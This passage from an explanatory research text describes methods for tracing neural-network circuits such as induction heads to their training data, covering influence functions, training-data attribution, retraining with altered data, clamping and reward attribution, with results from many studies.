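Later steps can amplify a push or undo it, and step-by-step accounts do not follow these consequences. An influence function estimates an example's effect on the finished network. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the average loss, and one example z then receives a small extra weight ε. The minimum shifts by about −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For any property f that varies smoothly with the weights, the rate of change is

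I(z, f) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

From right to left, ∇L(z, θ) is the example's push on the weights, H⁻¹ converts that push into a change in the weights, and ∇f(θ) converts the change in the weights into a change in f. With a single weight, H is the curvature of the loss. If the example's gradient is −0.2 and the curvature is 2, the weight moves by 0.1ε. If the curvature is 0.02, it moves by 10ε, because the other examples constrain the weight much less.

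The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes it far too large to store or invert. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its block of the Hessian has about 69 billion entries. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats a layer's inputs as independent of the gradients at its output, so two 512-by-512 matrices can approximate the block. EK-FAC uses these matrices to find the important directions, then measures the curvature along each from actual gradients.

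H is large, and it has no inverse because a network's loss is flat in some directions. Researchers add a damping term to make the calculation possible. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but a circuit usually forms long before that, so researchers need to check the scores against actual retraining.

### Tracing one attention head to its training text

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) use influence functions to estimate which training examples affected a particular part of the network, whereas most influence functions measure effects on the loss for some test text. They trained Pythia models of 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, saving checkpoints often enough to see induction heads form.

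They first located the unit and the period in which it formed. They gave each model random sequences that repeat, scored each head by how much it attended to the token it should copy, and tracked the score of a strong induction head during training. In the 14-million-parameter model, they analysed steps 1,000 to 1,999, which cover the score's steep rise and contain 1,024,000 training sequences.

They next restrict the gradients and the approximate Hessian to the head's own weights, which reduces the computation and leaves out direct effects on other components.

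Finally, a probe of the head's function replaces the test loss. For an induction head, the probe f measures how much the head's output directly raises the score of the correct next token in a repeated random sequence. The influence formula then gives every training sequence in the period an influence score. A positive influence score means that giving the sequence more weight would strengthen copying.

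Because the Hessian is symmetric, the score also equals the rate at which the loss on that sequence would fall if the weights moved to strengthen copying while raising the overall loss as little as possible. Under the approximation, a sequence that pushes the head towards copying is therefore also one that copying helps to predict.

Chen, Luo and Pan tested the scores by retraining with the same data order, random seeds and settings. They selected the highest-scoring sequences, up to about 10% of the total. Blocking these sequences' gradients made induction heads form late or remain weaker during the period, while inserting extra copies made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random sequences had a negligible effect. They got similar results for heads that attend to the previous token.

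The top sequences were full of repetition: XML files with recurring encoded strings, LaTeX, computer code, database rows, and junk such as "AczgAczgAczg". But counting repeated phrases did not fully reproduce the ranking. Chen, Luo and Pan built a control set that matched the top sequences in two- and three-token repetitions, subject area and unpredictability, and inserting it had a weaker effect.

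In another check, a language model extracted about 900 templates from the top sequences and wrote programs to fill them with new content. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the period by between 10% and 16% in the four models. The programs preserved the structure of the sequences but not their subject matter, so the sequences' effect on induction seems to come mostly from their structure.

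These experiments are strong evidence of causation, because changing the proposed cause changed how fast the heads formed. They are less decisive about whether copying was the effect that mattered most, because a probe for copying ranks text only by its effect on copying. To test whether the head formed because it helped with translation, a researcher could repeat the analysis with a translation probe and compare how well the two rankings predict which deletions delay the head.

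Chen, Luo and Pan made one such comparison by replacing their probe with one that measures where the head attends but ignores what it passes on. The sequences that the new probe selected sped up the head's formation less than those the original probe selected. This fits the view that training shaped the head to find the right token's earlier occurrence and also to promote that token.

In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads in these experiments. That does not show that the heads were responsible, since repetitive text could also train other components that use earlier context. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that a hidden common cause remains possible.

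Their method also measures only direct influence on the chosen head. An example that helps induction by shaping the earlier head that records the previous token could still receive a low score. One head may not represent the whole mechanism. In the 160-million-parameter model, changing the data weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26.

### Why the heads form anyway

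The induction heads eventually reached similar scores whether Chen, Luo and Pan deleted the top sequences or repeated them. This is puzzling if the heads exist because of those sequences.

The distribution of the scores explains much of it. The top tenth of the sequences accounted for at most half of the total influence. High-scoring sequences were spread evenly through the period, with no cluster just before the heads appeared. When Chen, Luo and Pan blocked the gradients of a random 95% of the training sequences during part of the steep rise, the induction score still went up. They describe the data as applying a "continuous, constant pressure".

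Particular sequences thus affected how quickly the head formed, while the pressure to copy came from a large part of the corpus. The head can still have an etiological function, because that depends on copying having repeatedly lowered the loss and the resulting updates having strengthened the head. An XML file can be part of that history even if the head would have formed without it. Similarly, natural selection for pumping blood did not depend on any one animal, and the heart would have the same function if a few of the animals that survived had died young.

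The result limits what a researcher can conclude from deleting data. If removing a suspected source of pressure leaves the final circuit unchanged, the source may have done nothing, or other text may have supplied the same pressure. How quickly the circuit forms can distinguish these possibilities. The deletions also covered only the period while the circuit was forming, so they don't show what would happen to a network that never saw repetitive text.

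### When an example matters

An influence score calculated at one checkpoint says nothing about other stages of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, recalculate influence throughout training, using a version that doesn't require the Hessian:

BIF(z, φ) = −Cov(ℓ_z(w), φ(w))

In the Bayesian influence function (BIF), ℓ_z is the loss on example z, and φ is the property of interest. As with susceptibilities, the covariance is over weight settings sampled near a checkpoint. Suppose φ is the loss on a second example. If the settings that predict z well also tend to predict the second example well, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative, so giving z more weight would lower the loss on the second example.

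Lee, Smith and colleagues derive two predictions by supposing that a Bayesian learner is moving from one solution, U, to another, V. Besides the covariance within each solution, the total covariance of two examples' losses includes the term

π_U π_V (difference in the first example's loss) × (difference in the second's)

where π_U and π_V are the probabilities of the two solutions, and each difference is between U and V. If V lowers both losses by 1, this term is 0.25 when the probabilities are equal but only 0.09 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. Influence should therefore tend to peak in the middle of a transition, most of all for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. It can also change sign, because two examples that call for the same change at one stage may call for opposite changes at the next.

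Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so the argument needs experimental support. Lee, Smith and colleagues began with a small linear network that learns the features of eight plants and animals. Such a network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then one mammal from another. Early on, the dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow, since both are animals, but it made the sparrow harder to learn once the network was separating mammals from birds.

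To check this, they retrained the network without the dog example and compared the other examples' losses throughout training. The differences followed a similar pattern to the estimated influence. They then removed the dog example for 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points. Removing it at around epoch 3,000, when its estimated influence was most helpful, harmed learning about the cat the most. Removing it at around epoch 6,000, when its estimated influence was most harmful, helped the most.

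Influences also changed sign in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. Very early in training, opening and closing brackets helped the model predict each other, but this relationship soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. When Lee, Smith and colleagues trained their own model of this size and saved it every 100 steps, the influence between repeated tokens in different sequences rose sharply while the induction heads were forming.

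They then used the timing to intervene. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, they quadrupled the loss on tokens that continue a repeated pattern, for 500 steps at a time. Doing this within the first 1,500 steps delayed the induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Doing it from step 2,000 to 2,500 changed little. Starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 sped up the heads' formation, with heads forming as early as step 5,000 instead of around step 7,000. Giving the same examples more weight can therefore delay or speed up a circuit's formation, depending on when in training it happens.

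This can be compatible with the steady pressure that Chen, Luo and Pan describe, because the two studies varied different things. Chen, Luo and Pan took high-scoring sequences from early, middle and late parts of training and swapped them into steps 1,400 to 1,500, where all of them worked. Lee, Smith and colleagues varied the time of use instead. Suitable text can be available throughout training while the network's response to it changes.

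When a researcher calculates the scores also matters. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used Mechanistic Data Attribution to choose training text for the matching step of induction. They compared text that scored highly while the circuit was forming with text that scored highly once it was working. After 1.2 billion tokens, training on the text selected during formation gave 2.57% lower overall perplexity (the exponential of the loss). Scores from a finished network reflect what now supports a circuit more than what built it, so using them to explain its origin confuses the two.

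An example's total influence over the whole run can hide this history. An example that strengthens a circuit early in training and weakens it equally later would have a total influence near zero, even though it may have been essential to the circuit's formation. To support a claim about selection, researchers need to measure the example's influence at each stage of training.

### One run or the average run

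Researchers can ask two different questions about how a training example affected a circuit. The first is how removing the example would have changed this particular training run, with the same starting weights and order of data. The second is how removing it would usually change the circuit if developers reshuffled the data and trained again. Biderman and colleagues point out that the answers differ, partly because data seen later in training has more influence, and that researchers often confuse the two questions.

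*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduces a method for answering the first question. If the initial parameters and data order are fixed, the trained network depends only on the weight given to each example. The method differentiates through every training step to compute each example's exact influence, without an inverse Hessian. When random 1% subsets were deleted from an image classifier's training data, predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For instruction tuning of a 2-billion-parameter language model, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

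A claim about a circuit's selection history must be based on the training run that produced the circuit. Suppose developers train ten networks on the same data in different orders. In nine, training on code produces the copying head, but in the tenth, repeated phrases in prose produce it before code has much effect. The average over the ten runs describes the training recipe well but gives the wrong history for the tenth network's head. A head's etiological function depends on what actually happened to that head or its precursors, just as a heart's function depends on its actual ancestry.

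Even a perfect prediction of how deleting data would change one run can miss part of that run's history. If two documents push a head equally hard and either would have been enough, deleting one makes no difference, although both contributed. A step-by-step account of the updates records both pushes but doesn't show whether their effects lasted, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other. Mechanistic Data Attribution uses a formula that ignores the order of the data, but its retraining checks keep the original order and seeds.

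Exact attribution becomes unreliable over a long pretraining run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models learning arithmetic from scratch. Over the full run of an 86-million-parameter model, the numbers grew until 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite. Capping the growth kept the scores finite, but they predicted retraining results barely better than chance, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. Over 100-step windows in a 152-million-parameter model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99.

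The rankings of individual blocks of text were also specific to one run. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the new ranking had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Patterns across kinds of text were much more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and in the larger model they appeared there at more than twice their share of the corpus.

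A kind of text can thus contain many influential blocks whose effects nearly cancel, so Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues also deleted whole kinds of text. Starting from a checkpoint where the skill was just appearing, they trained the larger model without worked examples, and it solved none of 200 test problems. When they instead deleted the same amount of random text, it solved 148. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so this result doesn't show whether the model needed them to learn arithmetic or only to learn the format.

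These results support claims about kinds of text better than claims about single documents. That fits the idea of selection for an effect, since copying is a kind of effect and can lower the loss on many documents. The researcher still has to establish which kinds of text shaped the circuit in the run that produced it. For now, the most dependable way to do this is to start from checkpoints saved around the time the circuit formed and run attribution over short windows of training. The MAGIC experiments attributed changes in loss, not in circuits, so using MAGIC this way would require replacing the loss with a probe and validating the scores again.

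### Preference pairs and rewards

Most of this evidence comes from next-token prediction, but a circuit that expresses doubt may depend more on later training. In direct preference optimisation, each training example is a pair of replies, so ∇L(z) becomes the gradient of the loss on the pair. Removing one reply would leave nothing to compare, so a more informative test is to reverse the preference or replace one reply with another that differs in a single respect. For example, if an honest "I'm not sure" is preferred to a confident mistake, the pair may reward caution, accuracy or just a shorter answer. Pairs that vary these features separately could show which one shapes the circuit.

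The frozen reference model in the preference loss is usually a copy of the network from the end of supervised finetuning. Changing an example from an earlier stage would therefore change both the network and its reference. An influence calculation that covers several stages has to account for both changes.

Reinforcement learning complicates the problem further because the network generates its own training data. In the simplest version, each reply pushes the weights by the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by its score minus a baseline, so a reply that scores below the baseline pushes the other way. Removing one reply from training changes the network slightly, which changes the replies it generates next and the scores they receive. A formula that holds the later replies fixed leaves out these effects, which *RL-IF* (2026) treats as a problem of "non-local" influence.

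If a reward model supplies the scores, the circuit's training history includes the human judgements that trained the reward model. To find out whether the circuit responds to raters' beliefs or to the facts, a researcher would also have to trace influence through the reward model.

Splitting the update by reward term is easier. If the total reward adds a score for correct answers to a score for polite wording, each score contributes separately to the change in the circuit's weights, and developers can calculate both contributions if they have kept the replies and the separate scores. To tell the error-trained network's history from the topic-trained network's, they would look at replies that contain an error or concern the subject, but not both, such as correct answers about drug doses.

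Developers have begun to use attribution in reinforcement learning. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), for example, uses approximate attribution scores to filter the replies that a language model trains on. It is less clear whether such scores identify causes. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested whether attribution could find the replies that taught it.

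Much of the apparent success had other explanations. Ranking training steps by gradient size, with no reference to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and equalled or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. In checkpoints where the behaviour had become nearly universal, fluency was at least as good a predictor of which replies showed the behaviour as any gradient method Nautiyal compared it with. After controlling for fluency, Nautiyal got results for individual replies that varied from run to run. Tracing a circuit to rewarded replies will require similar controls, and preferably retraining.

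### Self-monitoring circuits

Nobody appears to have traced a self-monitoring circuit to its training examples with any of these methods. A natural candidate is the circuit in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studies how language models detect concepts that researchers inject into their activations.

The probe would have to measure the circuit's effect on the model's reports about itself. It might record how much the circuit raises the probability of a correct report with and without an injected concept. A second probe could measure any general tendency to report something unusual, because training might have strengthened that instead. The calculation would have to cover components in several layers, and indirect effects would matter more than they do for a single head. Ordinary training data contain no injected concepts, so the highest-ranking examples would have to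 strengthen the circuit for some other reason.

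## Retraining with a suspected cause changed

To check an influence score, a researcher has to retrain the network with the examples in question removed or repeated. Retraining gives the strongest evidence for causation, the second of the four conditions, because the researcher changes the suspected cause and observes the effect on the circuit. Ablating the finished circuit can't replace retraining, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out for induction heads.

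### A fair comparison

The new run should start from the same random weights as the original and use the data in the same order. The researcher changes one pressure, for instance by dropping some tokens from the loss, and leaves every other setting the same. If the runs started from different weights, a head could form in one and not the other by chance.

Even when the runs share a starting point, the researcher needs a control run with a random change of the same size, because any change to the data slightly alters the course of training and may leave the network with less to learn from. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports a simple case, with models trained on speech recorded around ten children. Removing a child's own utterances gave an average loss of 9.761 bits per word on new text, while removing the same amount of speech at random gave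 9.504. The child's speech therefore helped the models more than its quantity alone would explain. Each condition used three random seeds, which guards against a result peculiar to one set of starting weights.

Researchers can also match conditions by replacing text instead of deleting it. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) replaced the original verb with an invented one in some sentences of a 100-million-word corpus. The study trained five models on each version of the corpus, which stayed the same size however often the new verb appeared.

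### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, applied this design to induction heads in a model with a billion parameters. They used the Pythia settings but left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had occurred together earlier in the text. An induction head can predict these tokens. The network still read the repeated text, but copying it correctly no longer lowered the loss. The rule dropped 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss, and a control run dropped the same number from each text at random.

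| Run, at step 5,000 | Accuracy at repeating random tokens | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens dropped | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Repeated tokens dropped | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Removing nearly a third of the tokens barely affected copying unless those tokens rewarded it. In the ordinary run, 12 of the 128 heads at some point gave more than 80% of their attention to the token they should copy, compared with only one in the run without the tokens that rewarded copying. Of the ten heads that best matched repeated text in that run, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary run.

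The experiment also helps test whether induction heads form because they copy or because they help with translation. Olsson and colleagues had found heads that do both. Dropping repeated tokens removes the reward for copying but keeps any reward for translating into words that the text has not yet used. If that reward had been enough to produce the usual induction heads, they should have formed anyway. Accuracy on eight word-translation tasks was 6.1% without repeated tokens, compared with 4.3% after ordinary training. Both figures are low, and heads in larger models could have a different history, but the result counts against translation as the main reason these heads form.

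Other abilities that rely on context also developed without the copying reward. Şahin and colleagues tested models on 34 tasks that require following the rule shown in a few examples, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing two other countries with theirs. Average accuracy was 19.5% without the reward and 20.6% with it. When the examples never contained the answer, the model trained without the reward did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. The sudden formation of induction heads is therefore not a precondition for these abilities, although its timing gave earlier researchers reason to suspect that it was.

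Some heads still attended to the right token in repeated text, which a reward for copying could not explain. Şahin and colleagues suggest that earlier heads record the previous token for other purposes, such as joining word pieces, and that later heads happen to respond to it. To test this, they inserted the output of an early layer at step 5,000 of the ordinary run into the untrained network. The highest matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the best at matching in the trained model. These heads evidently had a slight tendency to match from their random starting weights, which was a by-product until training strengthened it.

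The main comparison used one seed. Similar trends appeared in two more seeds, run on different hardware, and in a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters.

An experiment can also leave the data and the loss unchanged and supply the circuit's benefit by other means. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave models a built-in component that can copy a token from the context straight into the prediction. About 60% of the tokens in their training corpus had already appeared within the same stretch of 4,000, so there was a lot to gain from copying. The rest of the network then relied on fewer induction heads. We would expect this if induction heads form because copying lowers the loss, since less gradient is left to build them once something else does the copying. But the new component also gives gradients a more direct route into the network, so it changes more than the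 pressure to copy.

### Turning the pressure up and down

Wang and Murfet varied the strength of the pressure instead of only removing it. They used susceptibilities to choose which tokens to reweight. For small shifts in the training data, the measured structure responds roughly linearly:

dμ = χ dh

Here dh lists the changes in the weight of each kind of token, χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, and dμ lists the resulting changes in the measured structure. If a researcher wants a particular dμ, the smallest change in the data that should produce it is

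dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, a substitute for the inverse that works for matrices of any shape. Wang and Murfet call this approach patterning. In their language model, which had 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, one of the main patterns in χ linked the induction circuit to tokens that continue a repeated sequence. The calculation therefore came down to giving those tokens more or less weight.

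In one experiment, researchers multiplied the loss on the most strongly linked tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting. At 0, induction heads hardly formed. At 2 and 4, they formed sooner than at the normal weighting of 1 and matched repeated text more strongly. Models trained at 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained at 4 often had three.

A graded response like this is less likely to be a coincidence than the effect of a single deletion. But the tokens did not isolate repetition, because the same pattern in χ also involved word endings. Setting their weight to 0 also somewhat changed how heads responded to word parts, numbers and opening brackets. The rule that Şahin and colleagues used isolates repetition better, and the two experiments agree about copying. The timing of the extra weight also matters, since Lee, Smith and colleagues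 delayed induction heads by quadrupling the loss on repeated tokens for only a short period early in training.

### Suppressing a structure during training

Saphra's language models that fill in missing words developed heads that follow grammatical relations just before their grammar improved. To find out whether the heads were responsible, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, added a term to the loss:

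L = L_words + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

L_words is the ordinary loss on the missing words. A positive λ penalises the attention pattern, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The grammar test checks whether the model scores an acceptable sentence higher than a nearly identical unacceptable one.

| Grammatical attention | Loss on missing words | Grammar test accuracy |
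|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training made the models worse at grammar and at their training task. This is better evidence that the pattern is useful than ablating the heads after training would have been. Encouraging the pattern did not improve grammar and considerably raised the loss on missing words, so strengthening a useful structure does not always help.

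This experiment shows how changing the structure affects the network, but not what pressure normally produces the structure. To identify that pressure, a researcher could remove the loss on words that are hard to predict without grammar and see whether the attention pattern still forms. Penalizing attention between unrelated words would also help, by showing how much damage comes from restricting attention in general.

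The effects of suppression depended on its timing. After brief suppression, the pattern appeared sooner and more strongly, and the loss was slightly lower, though this advantage faded with longer training. At around 6,000 steps, models with the pattern suppressed found an alternative strategy. If the penalty continued beyond that point, the usual sharp rise in grammatical attention never came, even after it ended. Models released from the penalty in the middle of this change performed worst. A pressure that fails to produce a circuit when added late in training could therefore still have produced it earlier.

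### Clamping part of a circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened on the separate steps of a circuit. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences containing two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one of the characters without its label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network had to find the matching character in the context and copy its label. The loss stayed level for a long time, then fell abruptly as induction heads formed.

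Clamping means fixing chosen activations at chosen values from the beginning of training while gradient descent trains everything else. Singh and colleagues first gave the network a head that attended perfectly to the previous token, and the loss still fell abruptly, much as before. When they supplied the full output of the first layer, the fall took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything needed for matching and left only copying to learn, the loss declined smoothly from the start. They concluded that the abrupt change comes from learning together three parts that record the previous token, find the match and copy the label.

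A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose the circuit works only when their product is 1:

L = ½(1 − abc)²

The push on a is (1 − abc)bc. If b and c are both 0.1 and a is small, this is about 0.01. If b and c are clamped at 1, the push is 1 − a, or nearly 1, so a grows about a hundred times as fast at first. Training therefore barely strengthens one part until the others exist. The head that records the previous token may grow largely because copying is useful, although it copies no labels itself.

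Training on data with more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Each change to the data therefore affected a different part of the circuit, which a score for the whole circuit would not have shown.

### When two pressures go together

All these experiments are harder to interpret if two possible causes usually occur together. Suppose a network should report a signal s, such as whether its answer is wrong. Another signal p, such as whether the question concerns medicines, tends to rise and fall with s. The network's output is w_s·s + w_p·p, and the loss is half the mean squared error:

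L = ½ × average of (s − w_s·s − w_p·p)²

Let both signals have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let r be their correlation. The pushes on the two weights, which are minus the gradient, are

push on w_s = 1 − w_s − r·w_p

push on w_p = r − r·w_s − w_p

When both weights are zero, the push on w_s is 1 and the push on w_p is r. At r = 0.95, the proxy p gets 95% as strong a push as s. But p is useless once the network has learned s, because at w_s = 1 the push on w_p is −w_p, which drives w_p back to zero.

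w_p returns to zero slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.01 in the first 200 steps. By then w_s is 0.54 and w_p is 0.44. w_p doesn't fall to 0.05 until about step 4,600, because the remaining error is tiny and so is the gradient. A researcher who studied the period when the loss was falling would find that training had strengthened a response to p. Removing that response at step 200 would raise the loss about tenfold. The response to p did help at that stage, but only because the network had half learned s, and p could make up for the rest.

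At r = 1, the two signals have the same value on every example. Both pushes equal 1 − w_s − w_p, and the weights rise together to 0.5. Swapping the names of s and p would not change any gradient, checkpoint or influence score, so no record of this training can distinguish the two signals.

The rule that produced the reward may still be informative, just as the size of the holes in Sober's toy explains which balls get through. If a program compared each answer with an answer key, the reward depended on errors, even if every error was about medicines. But we cannot infer from the rule whether the circuit detects errors or medicines, since a circuit that detected either would have earned the same reward.

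Data that breaks the correlation can separate the two signals. The simplest step is to test the finished network on questions where the signals differ, which shows what the circuit responds to now. Finding out which pressure can build the circuit requires retraining. If the researcher chooses questions so that errors are equally common in every subject, r is 0, and a reward for flagging errors does not initially strengthen the response to medicines. If the same circuit still forms, it does not need the subject as a cue. A companion run could reward caution about medicines on the same questions. Because these runs have their own histories, they show which pressures can build the circuit, but determining whether each one did so in the original network still requires that network's records.

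### Two rules for the same brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets as correct or incorrect. A network could follow the Nested rule, which requires every closing bracket to have an earlier opening partner, or the Equal-Count rule, which requires only as many opening brackets as closing ones. Li and colleagues left out all strings on which the rules disagree, such as "))((", which has equal counts but isn't nested, so both rules fit every training example.

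The experiment covered 270 networks with one to three layers, which differed in number of heads, weight decay, starting weights and data order. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind it had trained on. On the kind omitted from training, most networks fell into distinct groups, with some accepting nearly all the strings and others rejecting most of them. One-layer networks never learned the Nested rule. Networks with two or three layers could learn either Nested or Equal-Count, depending on the settings and the seed. Weight decay made Nested more likely in two-layer networks but Equal-Count more likely in three-layer ones.

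The labels therefore explain why a network can sort the training strings, but not why it counts brackets instead of checking their nesting. Wang and Murfet showed that the training data can still influence which rule the network learns. When two solutions have equal loss, the Bayesian theory favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient, so they looked for strings that affect the two coefficients differently. Both rules reject the two kinds of string they used. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind, and the running count of closing brackets exceeds that of opening brackets for much of the string.

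Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each version of the data. They measured how often the networks rejected the omitted strings, which Nested requires them to do.

| Training data | Average share of omitted strings rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

When the training data contained more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. As predicted, these strings had raised the coefficient of the Nested solution and left that of Equal-Count almost unchanged. The "almost equal" strings were meant to make Equal-Count more complex, but they lowered the coefficients of both solutions, especially Nested's. The networks still shifted toward Nested as intended, though not for the predicted reason. A successful retraining experiment can therefore confirm a suspected cause without confirming the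 theory behind it.

The added strings changed which rule formed, but the specificity condition fails because training did not select any of these networks for checking nesting as opposed to counting. No training example made it better to reject "))((" than to accept it. If the training data also included strings such as "))((" with the label "incorrect", Equal-Count would make errors that raise the loss, and the updates would favour nesting because it rejects these strings.

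### Removing the pressure after the circuit has formed

Şahin et al. and Wang and Murfet both changed the pressure from the first training step, so their experiments test what builds an induction circuit. To test what maintains one, a researcher can start from a checkpoint where the circuit already works and continue training without the suspected pressure. If that pressure was keeping the circuit in place, the circuit should weaken, and ablating it should gradually have less effect.

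Two control runs should start from the same checkpoint, one unchanged and one with an equal amount of other training signal removed at random. The unchanged run is needed because some induction heads fade during ordinary training, as Xu found, so a head that fades after the intervention might have faded anyway.

Weight decay should stay at its original strength so that an unused circuit can fade, though this can take a long time. In a common version of weight decay, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, a weight that receives no other updates takes about 23,000 steps to halve. It loses only 3% in 1,000 steps, so a circuit may survive a short test even if it no longer has any benefit.

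The bracket networks contain a likely example of such a leftover. Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay classified the omitted strings by their first bracket alone, though they could not have been using that shortcut on the training strings, where it often fails. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut survived from early in training, because other one-layer networks seemed to pass through a phase of using it. No one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up using it.

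In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues came closest to completing a persistence test. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks often memorise their training examples first and learn a general method much later, which is known as grokking. Varma and colleagues explain this by efficiency, meaning how confident an answer a circuit can produce for a given total size of weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every example added but a general one does not, so weight decay favours the general circuit above some critical number of examples.

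The theory predicts that the general circuit will lose its advantage if most of the training examples are removed. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the full task perfectly and continued training them on small subsets of the examples. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on sums outside it fell from 100% to nearly zero, even though the general circuit still gave the right answer to every remaining example. The final accuracy was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory also predicts, and the result held on other tasks.

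This is strong evidence that the general circuit had lasted because it fitted many examples more efficiently than memorisation did. Producing correct answers was not enough to preserve it, because memorisation could do that too. The test worked partly because memorisation was available to replace the circuit, and a circuit with no alternative might last much longer.

How abruptly a researcher removes support can also affect the result. *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (2026) describes networks that learn with a built-in aid and then lose it. On tasks that involve retrieving an item from the context, networks kept the ability if the aid faded gradually, but did far worse if it was switched off abruptly. On a regression task, fading the aid gradually had little advantage over training without it. Gradual removal also seems sensible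 in a persistence test, although a loss pressure is different from a built-in aid. If a circuit survives a gradual change but collapses after a sudden one, the suddenness may have caused the collapse.

The obvious experiment for induction heads is to stop rewarding repeated tokens at a checkpoint where the heads are fully formed. Comparing the results with those of Şahin and colleagues would show whether the same pressure builds and maintains the heads.

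### When the circuit forms anyway

Models sometimes learn much of a pattern even when a suspected cause is removed from their training data. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a lovely three weeks", in which "a" comes before a plural. These phrases occurred in only 0.02% of the utterances in the training corpus. Models trained on the whole corpus got 70% of the test items right, and models trained without these phrases still got 47%. They had evidently learned much of the pattern from related constructions. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applies the same filtering and retraining to a wide range of grammatical phenomena.

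A pressure may have helped shape a circuit even if the circuit still forms without it, because another pressure may have taken its place in the retraining run. For example, if repeated text and translation could each produce a copying head, the researcher also needs a run with both removed. Comparing how quickly the head forms in each run helps too, since Chen, Luo and Pan found that deleting influential text delayed induction heads without lowering the heads' final scores.

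Components can also be redundant. Singh and colleagues trained their network with only one of its eight second-layer heads active, and repeated this for each head. Each head learned the task alone, though more slowly than all eight together. When all eight were active, the head that had learned fastest alone also became the strongest. The same pressure acted on all eight, so it explains why the network acquired an induction head but not why this particular head became the strongest, which depended on the starting weights.

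A circuit may disappear when a pressure is removed even if the pressure acts on it only indirectly. When Wang and Murfet gave repeated tokens no weight, the heads that record the previous token also developed poorly. Induction heads need the output of these earlier heads, so part of the damage to induction may have come through them. Clamping the earlier heads to a working state during retraining would show how much.

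### Seeds and cost

A general claim about a training recipe requires several seeds. Biderman and colleagues note that near the point where an ability emerges, random variation can split models into groups with different behaviour. In the bracket task, for example, a researcher who trained only one network could have concluded that the data always produce Nested, or that they never do. With so much variation, the researcher has to compare proportions across many runs.

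For a claim about one network's history, the run with that network's own seed matters most. Runs with other seeds show whether the intervention's effect was a fluke. In those runs, the corresponding circuit may form in different heads, so the researcher has to identify it by what it does.

The computing power required limits how often anyone can do all this. Godey and Artzi report about 50 GPU-hours for each of their 61 runs with 135-million-parameter models, and about 900 for each run with 1.7 billion parameters. A design with an original run, a targeted change and a matched random change, repeated over five seeds, takes 15 runs. At those rates, it would need about 750 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 13,500 for the larger. The largest current models are far bigger. Şahin and colleagues stopped their random control after 5,000 steps because of limited computing power.

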